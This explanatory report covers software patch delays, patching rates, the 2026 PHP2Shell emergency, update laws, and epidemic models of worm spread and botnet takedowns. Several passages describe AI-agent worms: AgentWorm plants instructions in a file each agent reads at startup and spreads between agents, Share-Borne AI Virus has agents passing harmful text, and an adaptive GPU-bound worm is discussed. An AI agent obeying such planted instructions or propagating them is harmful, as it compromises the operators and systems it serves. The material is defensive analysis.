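The delay starts once the developers have a patch ready. If the flaw is in a shared component, the manufacturer of each product that uses the component has to build a new version of that product, a stage called supplier integration. A home router may combine Linux, a chip maker's drivers and dozens of small open-source programs, so the manufacturer has to get the patch working with all of these and then test it on each model. Large manufacturers then send the update to a small share of devices, and to the rest if nothing goes wrong. Finally, each device has to install the update, and many have to restart before the patched code replaces the old code in memory.

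When several programs share flawed code, adding the fix to all of them can take weeks. In *The Attack of the Clones* (2015), Antonio Nappa and colleagues found that patches for the same flaw came out a median of 11 days apart in different programs, and up to 118 days apart. Attackers can use the earliest patch to learn how to exploit the programs that are still unpatched. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) tells developers not to put a repair in public code before users can install it, because even the title of the change can reveal the flaw.

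Makers can shorten some of these stages. Google used to take an average of 35 days to send Chrome users a security fix after the fix appeared in its public code. It cut this to about 15 days by releasing fixes every two weeks, and has released them weekly since 2023. Other delays are deliberate. Apple first offers a new iPhone update to people who check for it, and waits one to four weeks before installing it automatically on other phones.

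### Why makers release updates gradually

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent businesses a faulty update to its Falcon software, which runs partly inside the Windows kernel. The update was a data file for recognising new attacks. It used 21 input values, but Falcon supplied only 20, so the software tried to read the 21st from memory it should not have accessed. Windows crashed, and many computers crashed again every time they restarted.

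CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it had crashed about 8.5 million computers by then. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed treatment. Computers couldn't download the correction if they couldn't start, so staff often had to delete the file by hand, and many first had to find the recovery key for an encrypted disk. Six days later, CrowdStrike reported that more than 97% of its Windows installations were back online. Parametrix, an insurance company, put the direct losses of the largest US companies at $5.4 billion, more than Halstead and Righetti's estimate for WannaCry.

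CrowdStrike already released new versions of the Falcon program gradually, but it sent this type of data file to everyone at once to protect customers quickly against new attacks. If only 1% of computers had received the file in the first two hours, about 85,000 would have crashed. The other 99% would have waited two hours longer for the new protection, which is a short delay if a worm takes days to spread. CrowdStrike has since introduced gradual releases for these files and given customers more control over when they receive them.

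### How fast owners install patches

Researchers have measured how long fixes take to reach most kinds of device, but their methods differ. Nappa and colleagues used records from security software on 8.4 million Windows computers. *Deploying Android Security Updates* (Kailani Jones and colleagues, 2020) combined the release dates of phone makers and US carriers with web traffic from 9.1 million users. Verizon's annual *Data Breach Investigations Report* draws on vulnerability scans at companies and concentrates on flaws that attackers are known to use. For industrial equipment, Brandon Wang and colleagues (2017) repeatedly checked more than 100,000 devices reachable from the internet. The German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE (2020) examined the firmware makers offered for 127 home router models.

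| Devices | Data | Progress of patching |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome browser on Windows | 2008–2012 | Half of vulnerable computers after 15 days |
| Adobe Reader on Windows | 2008–2012 | Half after 188 days |
| Android phones on US networks | 2015–2019 | Median of 24 days for makers and carriers, then 11 days for owners |
| Business systems | Verizon, 2024 report | Half after 55 days, 92% after a year |
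| Firewalls and other equipment at the edge of a network | Verizon, 2025 report | 54% fully repaired during the year, in a median of 32 days |
| Industrial devices | Wang and colleagues, 2017 | Fewer than 30% after 60 days |
| Home routers | Fraunhofer FKIE, 2020 | 46 of 127 models had no security update for a year |

Chrome did much better than Adobe Reader largely because it updated itself without asking. Industrial devices are slow to get fixes because installing a patch may mean stopping a production line, so operators wait for planned maintenance. Wang and colleagues could see only devices exposed to the internet, whose owners may be more careless than most.

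The router figure covers only the makers' part of the work, and owners add more delay. In a 2024 survey by Broadband Genie, a British price comparison site, 89% of respondents had never updated their router's firmware. Some of their routers were probably up to date anyway, because many internet providers update the ones they supply.

Businesses have recently become slower at patching. In its 2026 report, Verizon found that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of flaws that attackers are exploiting, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time for a full fix rose to 43 days. That median must cover only completed fixes, since most of the flaws were not fully fixed.

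A patch's half-life is also a poor guide to how long the last few percent of repairs will take. If business systems kept halving the number of unrepaired flaws every 55 days, about 1% would remain after a year. Verizon found that 8% remained, because people who patch quickly finish early, leaving the systems that nobody looks after. Nappa and colleagues found the same pattern on personal computers. Patches for only 28% of the flaws they studied reached 95% of vulnerable machines.

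Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that let anyone read pieces of a web server's memory, including passwords and encryption keys. It became public on 7 April 2014. Zakir Durumeric and colleagues, in *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014), scanned for it by sending servers a malformed message that vulnerable ones answered and repaired ones ignored. The test did not expose any of the servers' data.

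"The Matter of Heartbleed" estimated that 24% to 55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular websites were initially vulnerable to Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library. Two days after disclosure, 11% were still vulnerable. Patching almost stopped after two weeks, and 3% remained vulnerable nearly two months after disclosure. In January 2017, the search engine Shodan still found about 200,000 vulnerable services.

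Patching also did not undo earlier thefts. An attacker with a stolen key could still impersonate a patched site, but only about 10% of the vulnerable sites replaced their certificates in the following month.

### PHP2Shell, October 2026

The largest recent test of emergency patching involved PHP, which runs on about 70% of websites. Two flaws together called PHP2Shell could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether this was a real emergency or whether the security industry overreacted. The main events were as follows:

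- 2024: A PHP developer noticed the first signs of one of the flaws while repairing another problem. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), nobody then knew a way to exploit it, and the security team could not agree on a repair.
- 11 August 2026: The security company Calif and OpenAI separately reported the flaw, and Calif showed that it could let an attacker run code. The Foundation's security staff made it their top priority.
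- Before 21 October: The maintainers arranged for the largest web hosts to get the patches early, according to Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*.
- 17 October: The first attempts to exploit the flaws appeared, as Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports.
- 20 October, 15:00 UTC: The flaws' identification numbers began to circulate online. The PHP project moved the release from 22 to 21 October, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026).
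- 20 October, evening: The security team for EU institutions published CERT-EU's *Critical Vulnerabilities in PHP* (2026), which advised organisations to prepare for immediate patching and to consider disconnecting anything they could not patch.
- 21 October, 13:35 UTC: Release manager Daniel Scherzer published the repaired code.
- 22 October: The internet company Cloudflare had seen millions of attempted attacks, up from tens of thousands in the first 45 minutes after the announcement, according to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*.
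- 19 November: Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, reported patches for seven more critical flaws, one of which existed because an earlier PHP2Shell repair was incomplete.

The longest delay came before a patch existed. About two years passed between the first signs of the flaw and the patch's release, a delay the Foundation blames on a shortage of staff and a rule requiring the security team to reach consensus. Each possible repair risked breaking existing websites, allowing a different attack or forcing changes to many add-ons. Once the team knew that attackers could use the flaw, it took 71 days to release the patch.

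Most server owners could not install the PHP fix as soon as its code was published, because they use ready-made packages from Linux distributions. Volunteers prepare many of those packages, and PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026) reports that two packagers interrupted their holidays to do it. One consultancy built its own package and patched its first client about 30 minutes after the release. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes other operators spending the day working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the update and how to tell that it had worked.

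EconoTimes' *Bitsight Finds China Patched Fewer PHP Hosts Than the U.S* (2026) gives the best figures for the following week. The security company Bitsight rechecked 9.47 million servers it had previously seen running vulnerable versions of PHP. By 27 October, 26.2% of those in the United States and only 3.8% of those in China were running a repaired version. At a steady pace, half would have been repaired after about two weeks in the United States and three and a half months in China. Scans of version numbers probably make patching look slower than it is, because a Linux distribution can repair an old version without changing its PHP version number.

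Many servers could not use the standard update because they ran PHP versions that the project no longer supported. A scan on the day before the release, reported in Modat's *Leaked Critical PHP Vulnerabilities* (2026), found 4.4 million PHP services on the internet. About 79% of those with a known version ran an unsupported one. The security team prepared fixes for three of the old versions, but only as source code, so someone had to build and install them.

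Even so, no wave of break-ins followed. A vice-president of Germany's cybersecurity agency told Politico that the flaws were harder to exploit than the agency had expected. Adrian Sanabria, a security analyst, found that none of the exploits published in the first week seemed to work. Attackers did get into decoy servers, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Chronicle.lu's *CERC Welcomes ‘Swift Response’ Following Discovery of PHP Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that Luxembourg's authorities had found no confirmed break-ins by 28 October.

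Luxembourg credits prompt patching, and Whittaker thinks the early patches for large hosts prevented many attacks. But about three quarters of the American servers that Bitsight tracked still ran a vulnerable version after almost a week, so the difficulty of the exploit must have protected many of them. That protection might not have lasted long, since one security start-up told CNBC that it had built a working exploit in less than a day.

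The emergency was therefore real, although the worst did not happen. Some organisations gained time by disconnecting servers. Dutch authorities and the European Patent Office restricted public services on 21 October, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Flaws Prompt Precautionary Shutdowns Across European Public Services* (2026), and banks and airlines in Japan took some services offline. Disconnecting a server protects it immediately, whatever stage its patch has reached, but few organisations can stay offline for the weeks that patching often takes.

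### Devices that cannot be fixed

PHP also runs the settings pages of many old devices. Sanabria mentions a 12-year-old D-Link router and network storage boxes. He considers them low risk as long as strangers cannot reach them, and thinks public websites should come first. That is reasonable for a company with limited staff, but a worm inside the network could reach these devices.

Most makers set an end-of-support date, after which they issue no more patches. In April 2024 a researcher published a serious flaw in several D-Link storage boxes and found more than 92,000 of them on the internet. D-Link had already ended support, so it told owners to replace them. Attackers began trying to exploit the flaw within days. Personal computers have the same problem on a larger scale. About 40% of Windows PCs still used Windows 10 when Microsoft ended normal support for it in October 2025, according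 to StatCounter's measurements of web traffic.

Buyers often cannot find out how long support will last. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission checked the makers' web pages for 184 smart products and found no support period for 163 of them. Some cheap devices cannot receive updates, and others stop getting them when the maker goes out of business. OpenWrt, a free replacement for the maker's firmware, supports more than 1,900 models of routers and similar devices, but few people have the skill to install it.

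Other devices have no known owner, such as a camera a contractor installed years ago or a server a company forgot after a merger. An outsider can sometimes trace the network such a device is on and warn the operator. Durumeric and colleagues tested these warnings for Heartbleed in a controlled trial. Within eight days, 39.5% of the networks they had emailed had begun patching, compared with 26.8% of those they had not yet contacted. Such warnings are cheap to send and clearly useful, but most recipients had not begun patching by then.

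If a device will never get a patch, its owner can disconnect it, replace it or restrict what it can reach, for example with the device profiles described earlier. A firewall in front of the device can also block messages that exploit a particular flaw, although an AI-driven worm may try another flaw.

### Waiting for new hardware

Protections such as memory tagging and CHERI spread only as owners replace their devices. For a simple estimate of how long this takes, we can assume that the number of devices in use stays constant and that every new device has the protection from now on. If N devices are in use and people buy S new ones each year, a device lasts L = N / S years on average.

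The result also depends on which devices people replace. If they replace the oldest first, the protected share after t years is t / L, where L is the average device lifetime, so it reaches 50% after half a lifetime and 95% after 0.95 lifetimes. If every device has the same chance of replacement whatever its age, the share is 1 − e^(−t/L), which reaches 50% after 0.69 lifetimes and 95% after three. Real replacement patterns are somewhere in between, because some people buy a phone every year and others keep one until it breaks.

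For phones, the 7.4 billion smartphone contracts that ComCom cites and about 1.26 billion phones sold in 2025, by the market research firm IDC's count, give

L = 7.4 / 1.26 ≈ 6 years.

This estimate is probably somewhat too long, because there are fewer phones than contracts. Industrial controllers, the small computers that run pumps, valves and production lines, last much longer. The US standards institute NIST puts the lifetime of industrial components at 10 to 15 years. At 15 years, operators replace about 7% of their controllers each year.

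Makers rarely add a new protection to all their products at once. Memory tagging, for example, took six years to go from Arm's published design to a permanent defence in iPhones. The middle row of the table therefore assumes that the share of new devices with the protection rises evenly from zero to 100% over five years.

| Assumption | Phones: 50% / 95% protected | Industrial controllers: 50% / 95% protected |
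|---|---|---|
| In every new device now, oldest replaced first | 3 / 5.7 years | 7.5 / 14 years |
| Introduced over five years, oldest replaced first | 5.5 / 9.3 years | 10 / 17 years |
| In every new device now, replaced at random | 4.2 / 18 years | 10 / 45 years |

The last row exaggerates how long the last old devices stay in use, since few phones work for 18 years. The middle row is more realistic but may be too optimistic for controllers, because factories often keep buying the same approved model for years after a newer one appears. In any case, a protection that makers started to introduce today would cover few industrial controllers before the mid-2030s. Owners could shorten the wait by replacing a few important devices early, such as the gateways between network segments.

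### Laws on updates and support

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to most products with a data connection sold there, including software. It entered into force on 10 December 2024, but its duties begin in stages. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of their products. This duty also covers products that were already on the market.

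The main duties start on 11 December 2027. From then on, makers may not sell a new product with a known exploitable vulnerability. They must repair flaws "without delay" and normally provide security updates free of charge. Where it suits the product, updates must install automatically unless the owner turns this off. Support must last at least five years, or longer if buyers can reasonably be expected to use the product for longer. It may be shorter only if the product's expected period of use is under five years. Each update must remain available for at least ten years after its release.

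Several of these rules address delays seen in the PHP case. Makers will have to keep a list of the components in each product, so they can quickly check which products contain PHP. If they find a flaw in a component, they must report it to the people who maintain it and share any fix they have written. But the law does not set a number of days for a patch, so authorities and courts will have to decide what counts as delay.

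The main duties also do not cover products sold before the deadline, unless someone substantially modifies them. The world's stock of IoT devices takes nearly seven years to replace, so at that rate such products would be in use until at least late 2034.

Britain's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act took effect earlier, on 29 April 2024, and requires less. It bans shared default passwords and requires makers of consumer devices to state how people can report a flaw and how long the devices will receive security updates. It sets no minimum support period, so a maker can comply by publishing a very short one. Laptops and desktops are mostly exempt. The disclosure rule mainly helps buyers who compare support periods before choosing a product.

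The US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a directive on 5 February 2026 about unsupported edge devices, such as firewalls and routers between an organisation's network and the internet. It applies only to federal civilian agencies, which must comply with it. They had three months to report which devices on CISA's list of unsupported models they were using, and have 12 months to remove those devices. They have 18 months to remove any other unsupported edge devices they have identified, and two years to set up a permanent process for finding devices whose support is about to end.

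Replacement is the right remedy for equipment that will never get another patch. A government agency can order it far more easily for its own networks than for private homes, but some of these devices may stay at the edge of federal networks until August 2027.

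## The race between infection and repair

Whether a patch half-life of two weeks or two months is fast enough depends on how quickly a worm spreads. Epidemic equations allow a rough comparison. In the simplest version, the outcome depends only on the patch half-life divided by the worm's doubling time.

### The growth equation

Suppose each infected device would infect β others a day if every device it attacked were vulnerable. If only a share s of devices is still vulnerable, it infects βs a day instead. The number of infected devices, I, then grows at the rate

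dI/dt = β s I

At the start, s is 1 and the number of infections doubles every T = ln 2 / β days. Patching then halves the vulnerable share every H days, so that s = 2^(−t/H) after t days. Adding up the growth over time gives

ln(I / starting number) = (H / T) × (1 − 2^(−t/H))

The bracketed term starts at zero and approaches one, so a single infection leads to at most exp(H/T) infections. The true number is lower because the worm spreads more slowly as it runs out of devices to infect, which the equation does not account for.

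| Patch half-life | Infections from one device if T = 5 days | Infections from one device if T = 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 2 | 20 |
| 15 days (Chrome, 2008–2012) | 20 | 3.3 million |
| 30 days | 400 | Every vulnerable device |
| 55 days (business systems) | 60,000 | Every vulnerable device |

With a half-life of 30 days and a doubling time of one day, the formula gives 10 trillion infections, several hundred times the number of devices in the world, so in practice the worm would run out of targets.

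Vojnovic and Ganesh (2005), in *On the Race of Worms, Alerts and Patches*, found the same relationship for worms that search for victims at random, with the final number of infected machines growing roughly exponentially with the infection rate divided by the patch rate. They concluded that automatic patching could work if there were a limit on how fast machines can scan for victims. The 2008 version of the paper adds that even simple worms require very fast patching.

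Because only the ratio matters, making the worm take twice as long to double helps as much as halving the patch half-life. Either change reduces the 400 infections in the table to 20. Defences that only slow a worm, such as segmentation or limits on new connections, can therefore be worth having.

Much of the growth also comes late. In the 30-day, five-day case, one infection becomes about 20 after one month, 90 after two and 190 after three. Owners who start patching faster after the first month can still prevent most of the infections.

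### Late patches and devices that never get one

If the worm starts D days before a patch exists, it grows unhindered by a further factor of 2^(D/T). A worm that doubled every five days would grow about 19,000-fold in the 71 days that the PHP2Shell patch took. A further 400-fold growth during the patching that follows would bring the total to 7.6 million infections from a single device. By this formula, releasing a patch one day sooner reduces infections about as much as cutting the half-life by 0.7 days.

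Patching before the worm appears has the opposite effect. If owners start patching one half-life before the worm arrives, only half of the devices are still vulnerable when it does, and the growth factor falls to its square root. In the same example, a 30-day head start reduces 400 infections to 20.

Infected devices also need cleaning, because a patch closes the way in but may leave the malware running. Suppose owners clean a fraction γ of infected devices each day, and a share u of all devices can never get a patch. The equation becomes

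dI/dt = (β s − γ) I

and s now falls towards u instead of zero. The outbreak shrinks in the end only if βu is less than γ. For a worm that doubles every day before any cleaning, β is 0.69. If cleaning a device takes ten days on average, γ is 0.1, so u must stay below 0.1 / 0.69, or about 14%. If cleaning takes 30 days, the limit falls to about 5%. A worm that doubles every five days is much easier to stop, because with ten-day cleaning u can be as high as 72%.

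Some kinds of device are well above the 14% limit. Fraunhofer FKIE found that 36% of the home router models it examined had received no security update for a year. If 36% of routers stayed vulnerable to a worm that doubled every day, owners would have to clean each infected router within about four days on average, and most would not know that their router was infected.

If βu is greater than γ, the worm never dies out. When cleaned devices are still vulnerable, the infected share of all devices settles at u − γ/β. If 30% of devices can't be patched, infections double daily and cleaning takes ten days, about 16% of all devices would be infected at any time.

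*AgentWorm* (2026) applies this kind of model to a worm that spreads as text between AI agents. The worm plants instructions in a file that each agent reads when it starts. In tests with five language models, 40% to 84% of attacks succeeded. For a population of 40,000 agents that each contact five others per cycle, the paper projects that 95% to 97% remain infected if operators clean 5% of infected agents per cycle, and 37% to 58% remain infected even if they clean half.

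The study concludes that frequent cleaning cannot prevent a large outbreak, but this depends on its untested assumption of five contacts per cycle. In its projection with one contact per cycle, cleaning half of the infected agents ends the outbreak. Its tests of defences provide stronger evidence. A sandbox that kept the agents from permanently changing their own files stopped all infections, whereas a list of approved commands blocked the harmful commands but let the worm keep spreading. The sandbox in effect reduces β to zero, so the speed of cleaning does not matter.

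An outbreak that eventually dies out can still be very large. Suppose 10% of devices are unpatchable, the patch half-life is 30 days and cleaning takes ten days. A worm that doubled every day would spread faster than devices were cleaned for about 130 days, long enough to reach nearly every vulnerable device. With a doubling time of five days, the number of infections would peak after 16 days, only about a third above its starting level, provided owners started cleaning on the first day.

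### Code Red and Slammer

Code Red is an unusually good test of the equation because it spread twice with the same code. The worm exploited a buffer overflow in Microsoft's web server software. Microsoft released a patch on 26 June 2001, and the first version of the worm appeared on 12 July. This version spread slowly because a bug made every copy try the same addresses in the same order. A corrected version infected almost 360,000 computers on 19 July. It then stopped spreading, as programmed, and started again on 1 August.

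Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, fitted the attacks recorded by one organisation to a growth curve that levels off. They estimated that each infected server initially infected about 1.8 others an hour in July and about 0.7 in August. They concluded that owners had repaired somewhat more than half of the vulnerable servers in the 11 days between.

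*Code-Red*, by Moore, Shannon and claffy, describes a direct survey that found fewer repairs. The survey checked 10,000 of the previously infected machines each day and found that only 32% had the patch before the second outbreak. That outbreak reached about 275,000 machines on its first day, about three quarters of the July total. The survey is the better measure of patching because it tested the machines directly. Part of the slowdown probably had other causes, perhaps including filters that some internet providers had set up. The equation explains the direction of the change, but a worm's speed is an unreliable guide to how many devices are still vulnerable.

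Slammer, which appeared on 25 January 2003 and attacked Microsoft's database software, was far faster. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that infections doubled every 8.5 seconds at first. The worm reached over 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes and infected at least 75,000. Microsoft had released a patch about six months earlier.

The difference in speed came from how the two worms contacted their targets. A Code Red copy had to wait for each target to answer, so it tried about 11 addresses a second. Slammer fitted into a single 404-byte message and needed no answer. An infected machine sent about 4,000 of these a second on average, as Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *Inside the Slammer Worm*, report. For a worm that picks addresses at random, β is the number of attempts multiplied by the share of addresses that belong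 to vulnerable machines:

β = 4,000 × 75,000 / 4.3 billion ≈ 0.07 infections a second

This implies a doubling time of about ten seconds, close to the measured 8.5 seconds. The same calculation for Code Red gives 13 minutes, which is too short. The rate that Staniford and colleagues fitted implies 23 minutes, and *Inside the Slammer Worm* gives 37 minutes. The formula therefore gives only a rough estimate.

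Slammer followed the growth equation for about three minutes. By then its copies were sending more than 55 million messages a second and had filled many of the network links they needed to spread. The worm carried no destructive code, but its traffic contributed to cancelled flights and cash machine failures. Many networks began blocking its messages within an hour. This reduced the congestion but protected hardly any machines, because nearly all the vulnerable ones were already infected.

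The next table shows how fast patching would have to be to keep one infection from growing more than 1,000-fold, if a patch were ready at the start. The required half-life is T × ln 1,000, or about 6.9 times the doubling time T.

| Worm | Doubling time | Longest acceptable patch half-life |
|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 8.5 seconds | 59 seconds |
| Code Red | 37 minutes | 4.3 hours |
| Hypothetical worm | 1 day | 7 days |
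| Hypothetical worm | 5 days | 35 days |

No measured patch half-life comes close to the first two limits. Against worms that fast, patches help only if owners install them before the outbreak. Chrome's 15-day half-life would be short enough against a worm that took at least 2.2 days to double.

### Faster worms, and worms that hide

Staniford and colleagues had predicted a worm as fast as Slammer the year before Slammer appeared. They pointed out that a worm that searches at random spends most of its time infecting its first 10,000 or so machines. An attacker can skip this phase by preparing a list of likely targets. In their simulation with 300,000 vulnerable machines, a fast worm with such a list infected nearly all of them in about 15 minutes. They called this a Warhol worm, after Andy Warhol's remark about 15 minutes of fame. They also calculated that a "flash worm" with a complete list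 could infect almost every vulnerable server in under 30 seconds.

Starting with many infected devices saves an attacker much more time when the worm spreads slowly. Growing from one infection to 10,000 takes just over 13 doublings, which is about eight hours at Code Red's speed but 66 days at a doubling time of five days. An attacker who already controls a botnet of that size could skip that wait, and defenders would lose the weeks in which the outbreak was still small.

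Speed also makes a worm easier to notice. Staniford and colleagues described a stealthier alternative, the contagion worm, which attacks only the machines that people connect to during normal use of an infected machine, so it never has to search for victims. They estimated from traffic on file-sharing networks that such a worm could have taken over more than 10 million machines in 2002 without producing unusual patterns of connections.

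Defenders start work on a patch only after someone notices the worm, so the delay D includes the time before discovery. A noisy worm that doubles every day and is discovered after five days has grown 32-fold by then. A quiet one that doubles every five days but stays hidden for 60 days has grown 4,096-fold.

### What an adaptive worm changes

The Toronto worm spread far more slowly than Code Red, but the laboratory results do not give a reliable doubling time because growth was roughly linear from the start, not exponential, over the five days the worm took to reach half of the 33 machines.

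Projections of that result to a larger network depend heavily on whether growth is linear or exponential. Linear growth at the same pace would add about three machines a day, or 100 in a month. If the worm had grown exponentially from one machine to half of the network in five days, it would have doubled about every 1.2 days. At that rate, it would infect some 20 million machines in a month.

The small network is one likely reason for the linear growth. The worm infected the easy targets early, which left fewer machines for each new copy to attack. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reports the same pattern in groups of AI agents that pass harmful text to one another. The first infected agents each infected 1.3 to 2.1 others on average, enough for exponential growth, but the number of uninfected agents fell so quickly that total infections rose almost linearly. A worm on a network with millions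 of vulnerable devices would take much longer to reach this limit.

A shortage of suitable GPUs could keep the worm's growth slow even on a large network. Each GPU can serve only a limited number of copies, so the worm could add copies only as fast as it found more GPUs. The Toronto experiment could not test this because it used a shared pool of GPUs.

Relying on linear growth is risky. The first version of Code Red also spread linearly, but correcting one bug made its growth exponential within a week. Guan and colleagues expect faster chips and more efficient models to speed up worms like theirs. Halving the doubling time would square the growth factor over the same period, raising the 400 infections in the 30-day, five-day example to about 160,000.

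Patching a flaw also reduces β less when the worm has other ways to infect devices. If one flaw accounts for a quarter of the worm's new infections, repairing it everywhere lengthens the doubling time from five days to only 6.7. The actual benefit may be smaller, because the worm can use another flaw on the same machine.

Suppose each device has n flaws that the worm can use, and owners repair each flaw independently with the same half-life. The device stays vulnerable until its last repair, and the maximum growth factor becomes

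exp[(H / T) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n)]

With three flaws, a half-life of 30 days and a doubling time of five days, one infection can grow to about 60,000, compared with 400 for a single flaw. The formula assumes that the worm spreads as fast through one remaining flaw as through all three, so it somewhat overstates the growth. A factory-set password that the owner never changes is worse than any of these flaws, because the device then counts towards u.

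Even without AI, a worm benefits from having several ways to spread. Nimda, which appeared in September 2001, used at least five, including email attachments, shared folders and infected web pages. Email carried it past firewalls that blocked direct attacks, and it survived on the internet for months.

Cleaning becomes less effective too, because surviving copies of the Toronto worm could attack a cleaned machine again. Owners would have to remove the malware and close every way in. Newly published flaws could also raise β during an outbreak. But Matsuoka notes that patching, isolating machines and cancelling stolen passwords still block the paths the worm spreads along.

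### Where the assumptions fail

The basic equation assumes that any infected device can reach any other device equally easily. Eshghi, Khouzani and colleagues point out in *Optimal Patching in Clustered Epidemics of Malware* that real malware often spreads very unevenly across regions and types of device. Code Red II, an unrelated worm that used the same flaw as Code Red, tried nearby addresses most of the time. This helped it spread quickly inside an organisation once it had got past the firewall.

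A few well-connected devices can keep an outbreak going. For a network where each device has k connections, *A Network Science Perspective on Evaluating Deep Graph Generative Models* (2026) uses a standard approximation. An outbreak can persist if the infection rate per connection, divided by the cleaning rate, exceeds

average of k / (average of k² − average of k)

If every device has four connections, the threshold is 4 / (16 − 4), or one third. If instead 90% of devices have two connections and 10% have 22, the average is still four, but the threshold falls to 4 / (52 − 4), or one twelfth. A worm would then need only a quarter of the infection rate to persist.

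Defenders can exploit the same unevenness by protecting the most-connected machines first, which is likely to achieve more than the average patching rate suggests. If they fully protect the 10% of devices with 22 connections, and the connections are otherwise random, each newly infected device can reach only 0.45 further unprotected devices on average, so the worm dies out even if every attack succeeds. *Share-Borne AI Virus* found a similar concentration among AI agents in one run, where 20 of the 23 infected agents traced back to a single starting agent.

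Intermittent connections can also slow a worm's spread. In simulations, *EpidemIQs* (2025) found smaller and slower outbreaks on a network whose connections come and go than on one whose connections are permanent. A laptop that is switched off at night, for example, gives a worm fewer chances to spread than the basic equation assumes.

On an uneven network, a delay also changes which devices defenders should patch first. *Effective Delayed Patching for Transient Malware Control on Networks* (Vuong, Lee and Eun, 2025) models an outbreak in which defenders have only a few emergency patches and each takes time to work. A patch that works at once is best placed next to an infected machine, but if it takes longer, that machine's neighbours will probably be infected before it works, so defenders should protect devices further away. In the simulations, this approach protected more devices than the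 alternatives, although real defenders would first need a reasonably accurate map of the network and the infections.

Patching also depends on the outbreak. Before Code Red returned in August 2001, the share of patched machines rose by about 1.5 percentage points a day, despite heavy news coverage. After it returned, the share went from 32% to 64%. A visible attack makes owners act, so the basic equation may overestimate a long outbreak. However, owners act late, and some Code Red victims caught the worm while installing the patch.

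Patching also does not follow a steady half-life. Dumitraș (2015) found that repairs of one Adobe Flash flaw began quickly, slowed and then came in a second wave. The same neglected devices may also miss several patches in a row and go uncleaned for months. This makes u larger and γ smaller among the devices where the worm survives, so averages can make an outbreak look easier to end than it is.

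The equation also assumes that each device starts attacking others as soon as it becomes infected. Code Red II waited a day before it spread, which made the original break-in harder to trace. *Internet malware propagation* (2026) adds such a hidden stage to its model and allows for relapse after cleaning. A waiting period slows the worm but also gives owners less reason to look for it, so a longer doubling time does not always give defenders more time.

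Chance affects a worm's spread most when few devices are infected. In a study of internet-wide filters, Moore and colleagues ran 100 simulations of a worm like Code Red. After four hours, the worm had infected 55% of vulnerable machines on average, but defenders would have to plan for 80% to cover 95 of the 100 simulated outbreaks. Defenders who prepare only for the average outbreak would therefore often have less time than they expected.

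## Stopping an outbreak and cleaning infected devices

Once malware is spreading, police, internet providers and device makers can cut it off from its operators, delete it from other people's devices or take those devices offline. The more forceful measures work against more kinds of malware but are riskier for the devices' owners.

### Cutting malware off from its operators

Most botnets receive commands from control servers, so the least intrusive way to stop one is to seize those servers or the web addresses that lead to them. Investigators must first locate the servers, and they usually need a court order in each country that hosts one. In March 2026 US authorities seized servers and domains used by Kimwolf and three other botnets, while Canada and Germany acted against the people running them, according to the US Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets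 responsible for record breaking attacks*. The four botnets had infected more than three million devices, Cybersecurity Dive reports. A seizure can cut off a huge number of devices from their operators in a day without accessing any of them. But the malware stays on the devices, and operators who still have even one working channel to the devices can direct them to new servers.

Glassworm infected software developers' computers, and its operators had four channels for reaching them. They used ordinary servers, and hid instructions for finding those servers in cryptocurrency transactions, the BitTorrent file-sharing network and the titles of Google Calendar events. CrowdStrike, Google and the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that tracks infected machines, cut off all four channels at the same time on 26 May 2026, according to CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* (2026). Glassworm had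 by then been active for more than a year.

The Sality malware infected more than 11 million devices over 23 years, according to CyberScoop. Infected machines passed orders to one another, so there was no control server to seize. Each machine kept a list of others and checked every 40 minutes whether they still responded. It accepted any new machine that replied correctly, without verifying its identity. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) describes how the company and its partners exploited this on 31 August 2026. They replaced the real entries in the lists with machines of their own, which cut the operator off from a botnet of over 15,000 computers. However, Sality remains on those computers and can spread without orders by attaching itself to program files.

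### Blocking by internet providers

An internet provider can also drop all traffic to a control server's address. This takes effect quickly and needs no access to customers' devices, but the provider has to know the address, and it can block only traffic that crosses its own network.

The US provider Lumen used this method against the KV botnet, which Chinese state hackers had built from home and small-office routers to disguise the source of their attacks. According to *KV-Botnet*, by Lumen's research team Black Lotus Labs, Lumen blocked the operators' backup server on 8 January 2024, 34 days after it first contacted a captured device. Another part of the botnet, which searched the internet for targets, shrank from about 1,500 active devices to 650 by mid-January, after Lumen blocked its servers in December and while the operators were busy rebuilding the main part.

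### Emergency updates

A device maker can often act without a court order, because owners have usually agreed to receive its updates. In May 2023, Barracuda sent a patch to its email-filtering appliances the day after it identified a flaw in them. Attackers had already been exploiting the flaw for about seven months, and the patch did not reliably remove what they had installed. Barracuda eventually told owners of compromised appliances to replace them.

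Makers can avoid part of this problem by sending a cleaning program with the patch. Microsoft has done this since 2005 with a tool that comes with Windows updates and removes common malware. Neither the patch nor the cleaning program helps if the maker has stopped supporting the device or the malware has disabled updates.

Sending an update to everyone at once is also dangerous, as CrowdStrike's faulty file showed in 2024. In *When it comes to keeping up with AI-powered updates*, Dear asks who would deal with half a million home routers if an automatic update disabled them. Most owners would be unable to download a fix because they connect to the internet through the router.

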